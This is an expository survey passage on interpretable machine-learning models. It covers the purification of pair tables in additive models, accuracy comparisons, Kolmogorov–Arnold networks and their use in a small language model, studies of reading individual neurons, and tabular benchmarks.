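Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, illustrate the problem with logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. All three of these models compute it:

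| Bias | Each per-input table (0, 1) | Pair entry, both 0 | Pair entry, only one is 1 | Pair entry, both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/4 | −1/4, +1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

In the first model, neither input appears to matter individually. In the second, each input appears to raise the output by 1, and the pair table appears to subtract 1 whenever either input is 1. A reader who saw only one model could draw the wrong conclusion about the inputs.

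### Purifying the tables

Lengerich and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by moving as much as possible out of the pair tables, a process they call purification:

1. Average each row of the pair table, weighting each cell by its share of the data. Subtract the average from the row and add it to the matching entry in that input's own table.
2. Do the same for each column, using the other input's table.
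3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
4. Centre the per-input tables and move the shifts into the bias.

The scores stay the same throughout, because every number that leaves one table goes into another.

For AND, suppose all four input combinations are equally common and we start from the first model above. The rows of its pair table are (0, 0) and (0, 1), with averages of 0 and 1/2. Moving these averages into the first input's table makes that table (0, 1/2) and changes the second row of the pair table to (−1/2, +1/2). The columns now average −1/4 and +1/4. Moving these averages into the second input's table gives it its final entries, −1/4 and +1/4, and leaves a pair table with 1/4 in two corners and −1/4 in the other two. Finally, centring the first input's table moves 1/4 into the bias and leaves entries of −1/4 and +1/4, which gives the third model.

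The pair table for logical AND has the pattern of exclusive-or with the signs reversed. Logical OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, has the same per-input tables as AND, but its bias is 3/4 and its pair table has the opposite signs.

The purified form is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) of the model. It divides a function into a constant, a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on, so that each part holds only the variation that simpler parts can't reproduce. Lengerich and colleagues prove that each round at least halves the amount still to be moved, and that one round is enough when all cells have equal weight. For models with tables of three or more inputs, the program purifies the tables with the most inputs first and works down.

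### The split depends on the data

Purification gives a unique answer only once the weights are fixed. The function is AND in every row of this table, and only the frequencies of the inputs change:

| Inputs | Bias | Per-input table (0, 1) | Pair entry, both 0 | Pair entry, only one is 1 | Pair entry, both 1 | Variance due to the pair table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 1 in 50% of cases | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 33% |
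| Independent, each 1 in 90% of cases | 0.81 | −0.81, +0.09 | +0.81 | −0.09 | +0.01 | 5% |
| Independent, each 1 in 10% of cases | 0.01 | −0.01, +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.81 | 82% |
| Each 1 in 50% of cases, equal in 80% | 0.40 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.10 | 17% |

When both inputs are usually 1, most zeros in the output occur because just one input is 0, so the per-input tables account for nearly all the variation. When both are usually 0, the output is 1 only in the rare case that both inputs are 1, and the pair table is needed to represent that case. A claim like "a third of this effect is interaction" is therefore true only for a particular population of inputs.

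The last row shows that correlation between the inputs also affects the tables. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) weights the cells by each input's own frequencies, as if the inputs were independent, so its method would give the last row the same tables as the first. Lengerich and colleagues instead recommend weighting by the true joint frequencies, which a program has to estimate from limited data. They tried equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two, and found that the choice sometimes changed the purified tables dramatically.

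Tables purified with weights that treat the inputs as independent also give the Shapley values of the score. An input's Shapley value is its own table entry plus half of each pair entry that involves it. For AND with balanced inputs, when both inputs are 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. These two values and the bias of 1/4 add up to the output of 1.

### What purification changed in real models

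Lengerich and colleagues purified a GA2M, trained in two stages, and boosted trees with two levels of splits. The boosted trees can put an effect in either a single-input table or a pair table from the start of training.

For Californian house prices, the trees' heat map of latitude and longitude showed the highest prices over the Pacific Ocean. The pair table included part of the separate effects of latitude and longitude, which reflect high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification removed the high prices over the ocean.

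Training in two stages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a GA2M that predicts deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the table for age but clearly changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pair tables. Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals because the pair tables had been masking noise. So in a model with pair tables, a smooth per-input table is weak evidence that the model responds smoothly to that input.

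Purification can also change the conclusions of experiments on artificial data. An earlier study tested random forests on several supposedly different genetic interactions and suggested that forests are poor at learning them. Lengerich and colleagues showed that, once purified, the interactions were all the same size and only the individual effects differed. They infer that forests find an interaction more easily when its inputs also have strong individual effects.

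### What pair tables add to accuracy

Lou and colleagues compared additive models with and without pair tables on ten datasets, with random forests as an unrestricted benchmark. The first five rows give root mean squared errors and the others give percentages of wrong answers, so the errors are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset | Pair tables | Per-input tables only | With pair tables | Random forest |
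|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Computer activity | 210 | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Telecommunications | 1,000 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| Californian houses | 28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Search results | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spam | 1,000 | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 1,000 | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Telescope signals | 45 | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 |
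| Printed letters | 120 | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Particle physics | 1,000 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

Adding pair tables reduced the error by an average of 16% on the first five tasks and 19% on the others, nearly matching the forests' 17% and 21%. The error roughly halved for telecommunications and letters but fell by only 2% for particle physics.

The results show that functions of two inputs can capture most of what a forest learns. But these models had far too many pair tables for anyone to read, so we can't conclude that a handful of heat maps would be enough. The pneumonia model described earlier has ten pair tables, which is closer to what a doctor could inspect.

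With thousands of inputs, even ranking all the pairs takes a lot of computation. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a model that selects inputs and pairs during training. The developer sets the number of one-input and two-input functions, which are small neural networks. At first, each input to a function is a weighted mixture of all the model's inputs. Over the first 4,000 training steps, the program concentrates each mixture on a single input, and then it fixes the selection.

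This selection saves a lot of computation. With 500 inputs, a neural additive model with a function for every pair would need about 850 million parameters, while one with 500 one-input and 500 two-input functions needs 7.5 million. On Kishimoto and colleagues' hardware, models with every pair ran out of memory above about 100 inputs.

They tested the method on six classification tasks with 561 to 5,000 inputs. These are the accuracies for 500 one-input functions, with and without 500 two-input functions, and for XGBoost, an unrestricted model of boosted trees:

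| Dataset | One-input functions only | With two-input functions | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Spoken letters | 95.8% | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| Pictures of clothing | 86.0% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Epsilon | 89.3% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Guillermo | 78.0% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 96.8% | 96.1% | 97.1% |

Pairs clearly improved accuracy on two tasks. On Epsilon and the handwritten digits, plain logistic regression was more accurate than any of these models, so pairs could add little. On Guillermo, a smaller model with 50 one-input functions and 50 pair functions reached 79.1%, higher than a model with 500 one-input functions, so adding a few well-chosen pairs can improve accuracy more than adding many single inputs.

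Because this method trains both kinds of function together, an effect can end up in either kind, and a reader would still need to purify the functions. Several functions can also select the same input, and the reader then has to add them up. Kishimoto and colleagues note that the method offers little advantage with fewer than 100 inputs.

Other recent work tries to choose better pairs or simplify the result. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) takes its candidate pairs from large pretrained models for tabular data. *BAM* restricts each pair function to an ellipse, and a reader can get the ellipse's position and shape directly from the learned parameters. This restriction avoids complicated heat maps, but it means BAM can't represent every interaction.

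### Two-input tables throughout a network

In *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Pozdnyakov and Schwaller instead use two-input tables to reduce the computation needed to run a network. They replace the one-input edge functions of a KAN with functions of two inputs. Each layer groups its inputs into fixed pairs, and every output has its own table for each pair. With four inputs, the first output is f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃, x₄).

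Each table stores values at the points of a grid, and the program interpolates between the four points around the input. This takes four multiplications however fine the grid is. Since there are half as many pairs as inputs, a layer needs twice as many multiplications as an ordinary layer of weights with the same shape. For tables with d inputs, the factor is 2^d/d, which is 2 for one or two inputs, 2.7 for three and 4 for four. Two-input tables therefore need no more multiplications than one-input tables, but they take more memory.

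On an H100 graphics processor, the tables run about eight times slower than an ordinary layer of the same shape, because they read memory less efficiently. The networks can still be faster overall, since a smaller one reaches the same accuracy:

| Task | Saving at equal accuracy, compared with ordinary networks |
|---|---|
| Imitating a large random network | Up to 6 times fewer multiplications, about 1.8 times faster |
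| Energy of distorted methane molecules | More than 10 times faster |
| CIFAR-10 images | 1.6 to 2.1 times fewer multiplications |
| ImageNet images, reduced to 81 × 81 pixels | 1.7 times fewer multiplications |

Pozdnyakov and Schwaller had not yet written fast code for the image networks, so the last two rows don't show a speedup. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the two-input tables were also more accurate than FastKAN, a KAN with one-input functions, even when FastKAN's functions had very fine grids.

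On the task of imitating the random network, the error was lowest with 12 intervals per input and rose with finer grids, even though training data was unlimited. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller suspect that finer tables are harder to train. With limited data, many grid points also receive no updates. A penalty on curvature fixes this by linking each point to its neighbours. A very strong penalty flattens every table into a plane, which makes the network equivalent to an ordinary one.

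These networks can't be read the way a GA2M can. A single layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 32,768 pair tables, and each table holds 169 values if every input has 12 intervals. The layer also pairs inputs by their order, so a heat map for two inputs isn't evidence that they interact.

### Interactions among three or more inputs

Pair tables can't represent an interaction among three inputs. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, and all eight combinations are equally common. Knowing any two inputs leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every purified per-input and pair table is flat, and FAST would find no pair worth adding.

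A three-input table would solve this, but 30 inputs form 4,060 triples, and a table with 32 bins per input has 32,768 entries. Displaying the table also takes a separate heat map for each bin of the third input. A reader can compare two maps side by side if the third input is a yes-or-no question, but an input with 32 bins would require comparing 32 maps, and most of their cells would contain little or no data.

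A model can become hard to read even without three-input tables. If one of 30 inputs shares a pair table with each of the others, describing its effect takes 29 heat maps as well as its own table, which shows only an average response.

To check how much they would lose by stopping at pairs, developers can train an unrestricted model, split it with the functional ANOVA, and measure how much of the variation in its predictions the constant, per-input and pair parts reproduce. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) did this for four families of models and found that these parts reproduced more than 80% of the variation on every dataset. The rest can still matter, as it did in the RNA-splicing data from the previous section, where an unrestricted network captured clearly more information than a model with a pair table for every two positions. Heat maps would show those pair tables accurately but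 leave out part of how the sequence controls splicing.

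## Reading networks with several layers of table neurons

Pair tables capture interactions by taking two inputs at once. Layers of table neurons capture them using only one-input tables, because each table in the second layer receives a sum that mixes several inputs. But a reader can then no longer tell how the output responds to an input by looking at that input's tables.

### Multiplying with one-input tables

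Consider a network that multiplies two inputs, x and y. It has two hidden neurons, which add and subtract the inputs:

h₁ = x + y

h₂ = x − y

The output neuron has a table for h₁ with the entries h₁²/4 and a table for h₂ with the entries −h₂²/4, and it adds the two entries it looks up. The sum is always xy, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. For x = 3 and y = 2, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6.

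The network has six tables. The four in the first layer hold straight lines, and the two in the second layer hold a U-shaped curve and an inverted one. No table shows a product. The tables for x also give no hint that its effect depends on y, yet raising x from 3 to 4 can raise or lower the output:

| Value of y | Change in the h₁ entry | Change in the h₂ entry | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
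| 2 | 6.25 to 9 (+2.75) | −0.25 to −1 (−0.75) | +2 |
| −2 | 0.25 to 1 (+0.75) | −6.25 to −9 (−2.75) | −2 |

In both rows, the tables for x add 1 to each of h₁ and h₂. The value of y determines where on the two curves these steps fall, and therefore how much each step changes the output.

Other tables can compute the same product. If both inputs are positive, one hidden neuron can add log x and log y, and an exponential table can turn that sum into xy. Even within one design, doubling every entry in the tables that feed h₁ and changing the next table to h₁²/16 leaves every output the same. The size of the entries in a first-layer table therefore means nothing by itself, and ranking inputs by it no longer works.

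Tests that use only a network's predictions still work. For the records (3, 2) and (1, 1), Di Cecco's four-prediction test gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, which shows that the inputs interact but not that the network multiplies them.

### What the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem promises

KANs take their name from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It covers every continuous function of n inputs on a bounded range. As *Rethinking the Function of Neurons in KANs* (2024) sets it out, each such function can be written as

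f(x₁, …, x_n) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1})

where each s is itself a sum of one-input functions, s_q = φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(x_n). For two inputs, this takes ten inner functions (φ) and five outer ones (Φ). For eight inputs, it takes 136 and 17.

The theorem guarantees an exact match. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remarks that this seems too good to be true for a function like xy, which is not a sum. The example above shows how it is possible with only two outer functions, both smooth.

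Other functions may need much rougher curves. The paper that introduced today's KANs, *KAN* (2024), warns that the one-input functions can be non-smooth or even fractal, and so impossible to learn in practice. No table with a limited number of bins can store a fractal curve exactly. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) adds that constructive proofs typically produce highly erratic one-input functions. Mathematicians can limit how steep these functions get, but then they need a large number of functions.

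The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the functions from data. According to *Rethinking the Function of Neurons in KANs*, finding them with smooth splines in the theorem's two-layer form is impractical, so KANs add more layers. The original paper's optimism is based on the assumption that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and combine only a few quantities at a time. A KAN's readability depends much more on this assumption about the data than on the theorem.

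### From curves to a formula

The usual way to read a layered KAN is to shrink it until a person can inspect it, then replace its curves with formulas:

1. Train the network with a penalty that pushes unimportant edge functions towards zero.
2. Prune the nodes or functions with little effect, retrain, and repeat.
3. Plot the edge functions that remain.
4. Fit each one with a formula of the form a·g(bx + c) + d, where g comes from a library of standard functions such as the sine, the square and the exponential.
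5. Retrain the constants, put the formulas together and simplify the result.

In the multiplication network, step 4 would give four straight lines and two squares. Step 5 would simplify them to xy, an interaction that no single plot shows.

Step 4 is fragile because different formulas can fit the same curve. Between −1 and 1, the cubic x − x³/6 differs from sin x by less than 0.01, but at x = 4 the sine is −0.76 and the cubic is −6.7. A reader who picks the wrong one gets a formula that matches the data but misdescribes the law behind them. Fitting the curves separately also ignores that a small error in one layer changes the next layer's input.

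Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested how much these problems matter by comparing separate fitting with a method that evaluates each formula inside the network. This method takes the most important remaining edge function, tries each of 25 standard forms in its place, and briefly retrains the whole network each time. It keeps the form that gives the lowest error and moves on to the next function.

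The test data came from ten known physics equations. The networks had one hidden layer with two nodes that multiply their inputs, so the edge functions didn't have to create every product. Sovrano and colleagues varied the network width, the penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds one at a time.

Fitting inside the network gave the lowest median test error on seven of the ten equations. Its error was 63% to 99.8% lower than that of separate fitting with splines, a statistically significant difference for six of the seven. On the other three equations, separate fitting with bell-shaped basis functions instead of splines gave the lowest error. The kind of curve can therefore matter as much as the method for choosing formulas.

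On one equation, separate fitting had an average error of 1,310 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. Fitting inside the network had an average error of 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

These figures measure how well the formulas predict, not whether different runs produce the same formula. Two runs could both have low errors and still suggest different laws. Sovrano and colleagues inspected the formulas by eye and left a numerical measure of agreement to future work.

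A more basic problem is that training may not produce meaningful curves. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a KAN that learned to predict sin(x)/x accurately, but whose edge functions didn't correspond to a sine and a division. The paper proposes offering the network standard formulas during training and letting it use free-form curves only where the formulas don't fit well enough.

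The starting values can also affect the shape of a trained function. In *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026), networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from training sets of three sizes, each time starting from the same random edge functions. Several trained functions kept the main shape they had before training. A prominent arch in a plot may therefore come from the random starting values rather than the digits, so it helps to compare each plot with the same function before training.

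### A language model with 884,736 edge functions

The physics networks were small enough to turn into formulas. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) trained a language model, a transformer with about ten million parameters, on 60,000 short conversations with a fictional fish. In each of its six layers, an attention part moves information between words, and a feed-forward part then transforms the 384 numbers that represent each word. Alves and Vicente replaced each feed-forward part with a KAN layer that has 384 inputs and 384 outputs. Each KAN layer has 384 × 384 = 147,456 edge functions, so the six layers have 884,736 in total.

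They computed all of these functions at 200 points each. To measure how far a function departs from a straight line, they used this score:

nonlinearity = size of (function − best straight line) / size of the function

The score is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a function whose best-fitting line is zero everywhere. Alves and Vicente counted functions scoring above 0.1 as nonlinear, and 87.8% met this threshold. Only 0.4% had outputs close enough to zero to count as inactive.

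For the 50 most active functions in each layer, Alves and Vicente also tried fitting six simple forms, including a straight line, a cubic and two S-shaped curves. In 93.3% of cases, one of these forms explained more than 99% of the function's variation. The best form was usually a cubic. They don't treat these fits as laws, because a low-degree polynomial can match almost any smooth curve over a short range. The fits also cover only 300 functions, or about one in 3,000.

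Finally, they found that removing the least active 20–25% of functions raised the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, by less than 0.005 from 0.282.

### Controls for the language-model study

Alves and Vicente repeated the measurements on a second model, trained on ordinary text from BabyLM, a collection of about ten million words that includes speech to children. They also measured an untrained version, which still had its random starting values:

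| Measure | Fish model | BabyLM model | BabyLM model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Nonlinear functions | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive functions | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Close fits to a simple form, among the most active | 93.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |

The two trained models agree closely, so the results don't depend on the unusual fish conversations. The untrained model has just as many nonlinear functions, so the 87.8% figure is weak evidence about what the model learned. Training did make the most active functions simpler, raising the share of close fits from 64.3% to 92.8%.

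Alves and Vicente also varied one input to the feed-forward part of an ordinary network, held the others at zero and recorded each output. These curves had a median nonlinearity of 0.268, almost the same as in the KAN. Unlike the KAN's curves, which are exact whatever the other inputs are, they change when the other inputs change.

Pruning worked in the ordinary network as well. This table shows how much the loss rose when Alves and Vicente removed edge functions from the KAN or hidden neurons from the ordinary network:

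| Share removed | KAN, least active | KAN, random | Ordinary network, least active | Ordinary network, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

The KAN lost slightly less performance than the ordinary network when the least active parts were removed first. Its ranking also came from the curves alone, without running any text through the model. In the KAN, removing functions at random did far more damage than removing the least active ones, which shows that the activity measure picks out functions that matter. In the ordinary network, choosing neurons by activity was no better than choosing at random until more than 30% had been removed.

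The most important control concerns the grid, which sets how finely each spline can bend. The main model's splines had only two grid intervals, so each edge function was a mixture of just six fixed shapes. With so few shapes available, simple curves are almost inevitable. Alves and Vicente trained the fish model again with finer grids:

| Grid intervals | Validation loss | Variation that four basic shapes explain | Close fits to a simple form |
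|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

In the fish model, the share of close fits fell from 93–97% with two intervals to 13.3% with ten. Alves and Vicente conclude that the simple formulas reflect the coarse grid rather than KANs in general. They rule out poor training as the cause because the first three losses are comparable. This is debatable because the loss rose by 0.083 between two intervals and ten, about seven times the spread among the nine network designs they compared on the same data. The networks with finer grids may have rough functions partly because they learned the task less well.

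Either way, the finer grids did not help on this task, so a developer who wants readable functions has good reason to keep the grid coarse. The functions are then readable because the developer chose a coarse grid, just as a table is readable when someone chooses to give it only six bins.

### Results on language benchmarks

A readable design is more attractive if it costs no accuracy. Alves and Vicente compared several feed-forward designs on the BabyLM text, using ten random seeds for each of the four main ones. Two were ordinary designs, known as GELU and SwiGLU. The other two were KAN variants, one built from Chebyshev polynomials and one from ratios of polynomials. The main test, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences and counts how often it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. A supplement adds further pairs, and EWoK tests knowledge of the world. Guessing would score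 50% on all three:

| Design | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (ordinary) | 3.770 | 63.03% | 54.11% | 50.21% |
| Chebyshev KAN | 3.781 | 62.77% | 53.95% | 49.73% |
| Rational KAN | 3.800 | 63.13% | 54.02% | 50.36% |
| GELU (ordinary) | 3.820 | 62.44% | 54.42% | 49.77% |

No design was consistently better. The rational KAN scored a statistically significant 0.7 points higher than GELU on BLiMP, but GELU scored highest on the supplement. All four scored around chance on EWoK.

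The two KAN variants in this table keep the large weight matrices of an ordinary network and share a few learned curves among groups of neurons, so they lack the separate curve for each connection that makes a KAN readable. The spline design, whose 884,736 curves Alves and Vicente examined, does have one for each connection, but it scored about four points lower on a shorter version of BLiMP, at about 59% against about 63% for the four designs in the table.

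Results for larger models were no more encouraging. At about 125 million parameters, a model that used a tiny network for each edge function had a perplexity of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an ordinary model (lower is better). At about 286 million, the rational KAN also fell behind after the same number of training steps. Each of these comparisons is based on a single run. Alves and Vicente recommend KANs as tools for studying networks, but not yet as replacements for ordinary feed-forward layers.

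### Plotting every function is not the same as understanding the network

Alves and Vicente could plot every edge function in their model exactly, but looking at each plot for ten seconds would take almost 2,500 hours. Pruning a quarter of the functions would still leave more than 660,000. Fitting formulas with the method of Sovrano and colleagues would take 25 trials of 100 training steps per function, or about 2.2 billion steps for the whole model.

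Even with unlimited time, a reader would not know what the inputs mean or how the functions combine. A doctor understands a table whose axis is age or temperature, but the axis of an edge function inside a language model shows one of 384 internal numbers, which has no agreed meaning. Each output of a KAN layer is the sum of 384 such functions, and later layers transform that sum again. Alves and Vicente therefore say that claims about how the model carries out a task would need separate experiments that change parts of the model and observe the effect.

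The collider network described earlier avoided both problems, because its eight inputs were physical measurements and it had only one layer.

Critics have questioned whether KANs are a distinct kind of network. A commenter on *KAN*, a link post by Gunnar_Zarncke (2024) on the forum LessWrong, had reviewed the original paper and called it good but "more hype than substance". The commenter argued that the paper hardly uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem and that a KAN is an ordinary network with splines as its activation functions.

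The mathematics supports the second point. A spline is a weighted sum of fixed bumps, so a KAN layer gives the same results as a layer of weighted-sum neurons whose inputs have first passed through those bumps. Likewise, a table neuron gives the same results as a weighted-sum neuron with one-hot inputs. But one form can still be easier to read than the other. Most people would rather read seven table entries than seven weights on recoded inputs, even though the numbers are the same.

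Defenders stress that a KAN's curves are part of its computation. *SW-KAN* (2026) contrasts this with explanations added after training, and calls KANs interpretable in a mathematically meaningful sense because researchers can inspect the edge functions and extract formulas. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also describe the structure as more interpretable and cite the rediscovery of known physical equations. They add that nobody has convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

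The evidence supports the defenders for small networks with meaningful inputs, provided that the data follow a simple formula and the result holds up when training is repeated. The critics have the better case for large networks. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* acknowledges that formulas may describe individual edge functions but calls analyzing every edge impractical at scale. In that study, a network with nearly five times as many edge functions mostly contained more copies of the same few shapes. Grouping similar curves could leave fewer to read, but it wouldn't explain why the network needs so many or what each one contributes.

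### Reading ordinary neurons instead

Layered table neurons may be hard to understand, but they should be compared with the weighted-sum neurons of an ordinary language model. Researchers had largely given up on reading those neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity in terms of features that are easier to name. In 2026, several groups returned to studying the neurons themselves.

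*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, for the company Goodfire) then studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. This model passes each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

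Tigges and colleagues also traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the others. AI agents then ran experiments and wrote a short description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to decide whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
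- **Simulation.** The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the lost performance that it was possible to restore.
- **Writing new text.** The descriptions helped the agents write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because most of the random text it uses is unrelated to the neuron. The simulation test is harder and more informative, but it covers only strong activations.

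Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published a month earlier. Preliminary checks of another model, Qwen3-32B, led Cammarata to estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job for each sign of their activation, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activations matter.

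The claim that few neurons matter at a time may not hold in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining one prediction therefore involves more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues also left out a group of neurons that is active for every token. With those included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%.

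A neuron can be described by what activates it or by how it affects the output, and the two descriptions can differ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer.

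In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

These descriptions are approximate, unlike an edge function's plot, but they have the advantage of connecting a neuron to words and ideas that people recognize. The researchers also tested the descriptions by using them to predict how the neuron would respond to other text. Alves and Vicente measured the shapes of edge functions but didn't test whether anyone could describe what a function does for the model. A fair comparison would test descriptions of KAN edge functions in the same way.

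Sparse networks, in which most weights are forced to zero, are a middle option between the two. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could far more often find a short rule for when a single weight matters in sparse models than in dense ones (see the first section). In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in the rules' scores reflected real differences between weights rather than the choice of test text, compared with 47% in the dense Pythia-70m.

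One neuron in the sparse model for Python code responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. A reader can list all nine contributions to this neuron's score, as with a table neuron, and also describe when each weight matters.

However, most of the rules depend on no more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Barez and colleagues also report that sparse training needs much more computation than ordinary training and tends to reduce performance, and that keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

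## Weighing accuracy and human understanding

A table neuron is a good choice if it predicts about as well as a more flexible model, or if people learn enough from its tables to make up for its lower accuracy. Researchers have compared the accuracy of additive models and other models on many datasets, but they have tested much less often whether people read the tables correctly.

### Accuracy on tabular data

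Additive models are most competitive on tabular data, which have one row per example and one column per input. Seet and colleagues explain that the order of the columns carries no information, unlike the order of pixels in an image or words in a sentence. A model therefore loses less accuracy by treating each column separately.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets with 500 to 250,000 training examples. They tested most models with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings, and as a weighted combination of versions with different settings. They rated the models using the Elo system from chess. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91% of datasets.

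| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and combined | Average shortfall from the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (dense network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 1317 | 1346 | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 14.9% |
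| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 | 30.6% |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM perform equally well. Tuning and combining add 326 points to LightGBM's score but only 90 to the EBM's, so LightGBM should then beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets.

The last column shows how much lower the best error on each dataset was, on average, than the error of each model's tuned and combined version. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.90, an error 14.4% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.914. No model is best on every dataset, so even RealMLP has a gap of 6.4%. An EBM had the best result on two of the 51 datasets, as many as LightGBM.

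The ratings may overstate what a single set of per-input tables can do, because EBMs can also include tables for pairs of inputs, and each EBM result averages at least eight models from cross-validation. An average of additive models is still additive if the models predict numbers, but usually not if the program averages probabilities.

TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. It accepts at most 10,000 training examples, so Erickson and colleagues substituted the default random forest's results on the 18 datasets outside its limits. On the remaining 33, it beat the other models by a large margin. *Agentic-imodels* reports a similar result for the newer TabPFN-2.5, which predicted best among 16 standard models on 65 regression datasets with at most 1,000 examples each. Additive models can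 outperform dense networks trained from scratch on small datasets, as they did on some of Di Cecco's, but foundation models also do well on small datasets.

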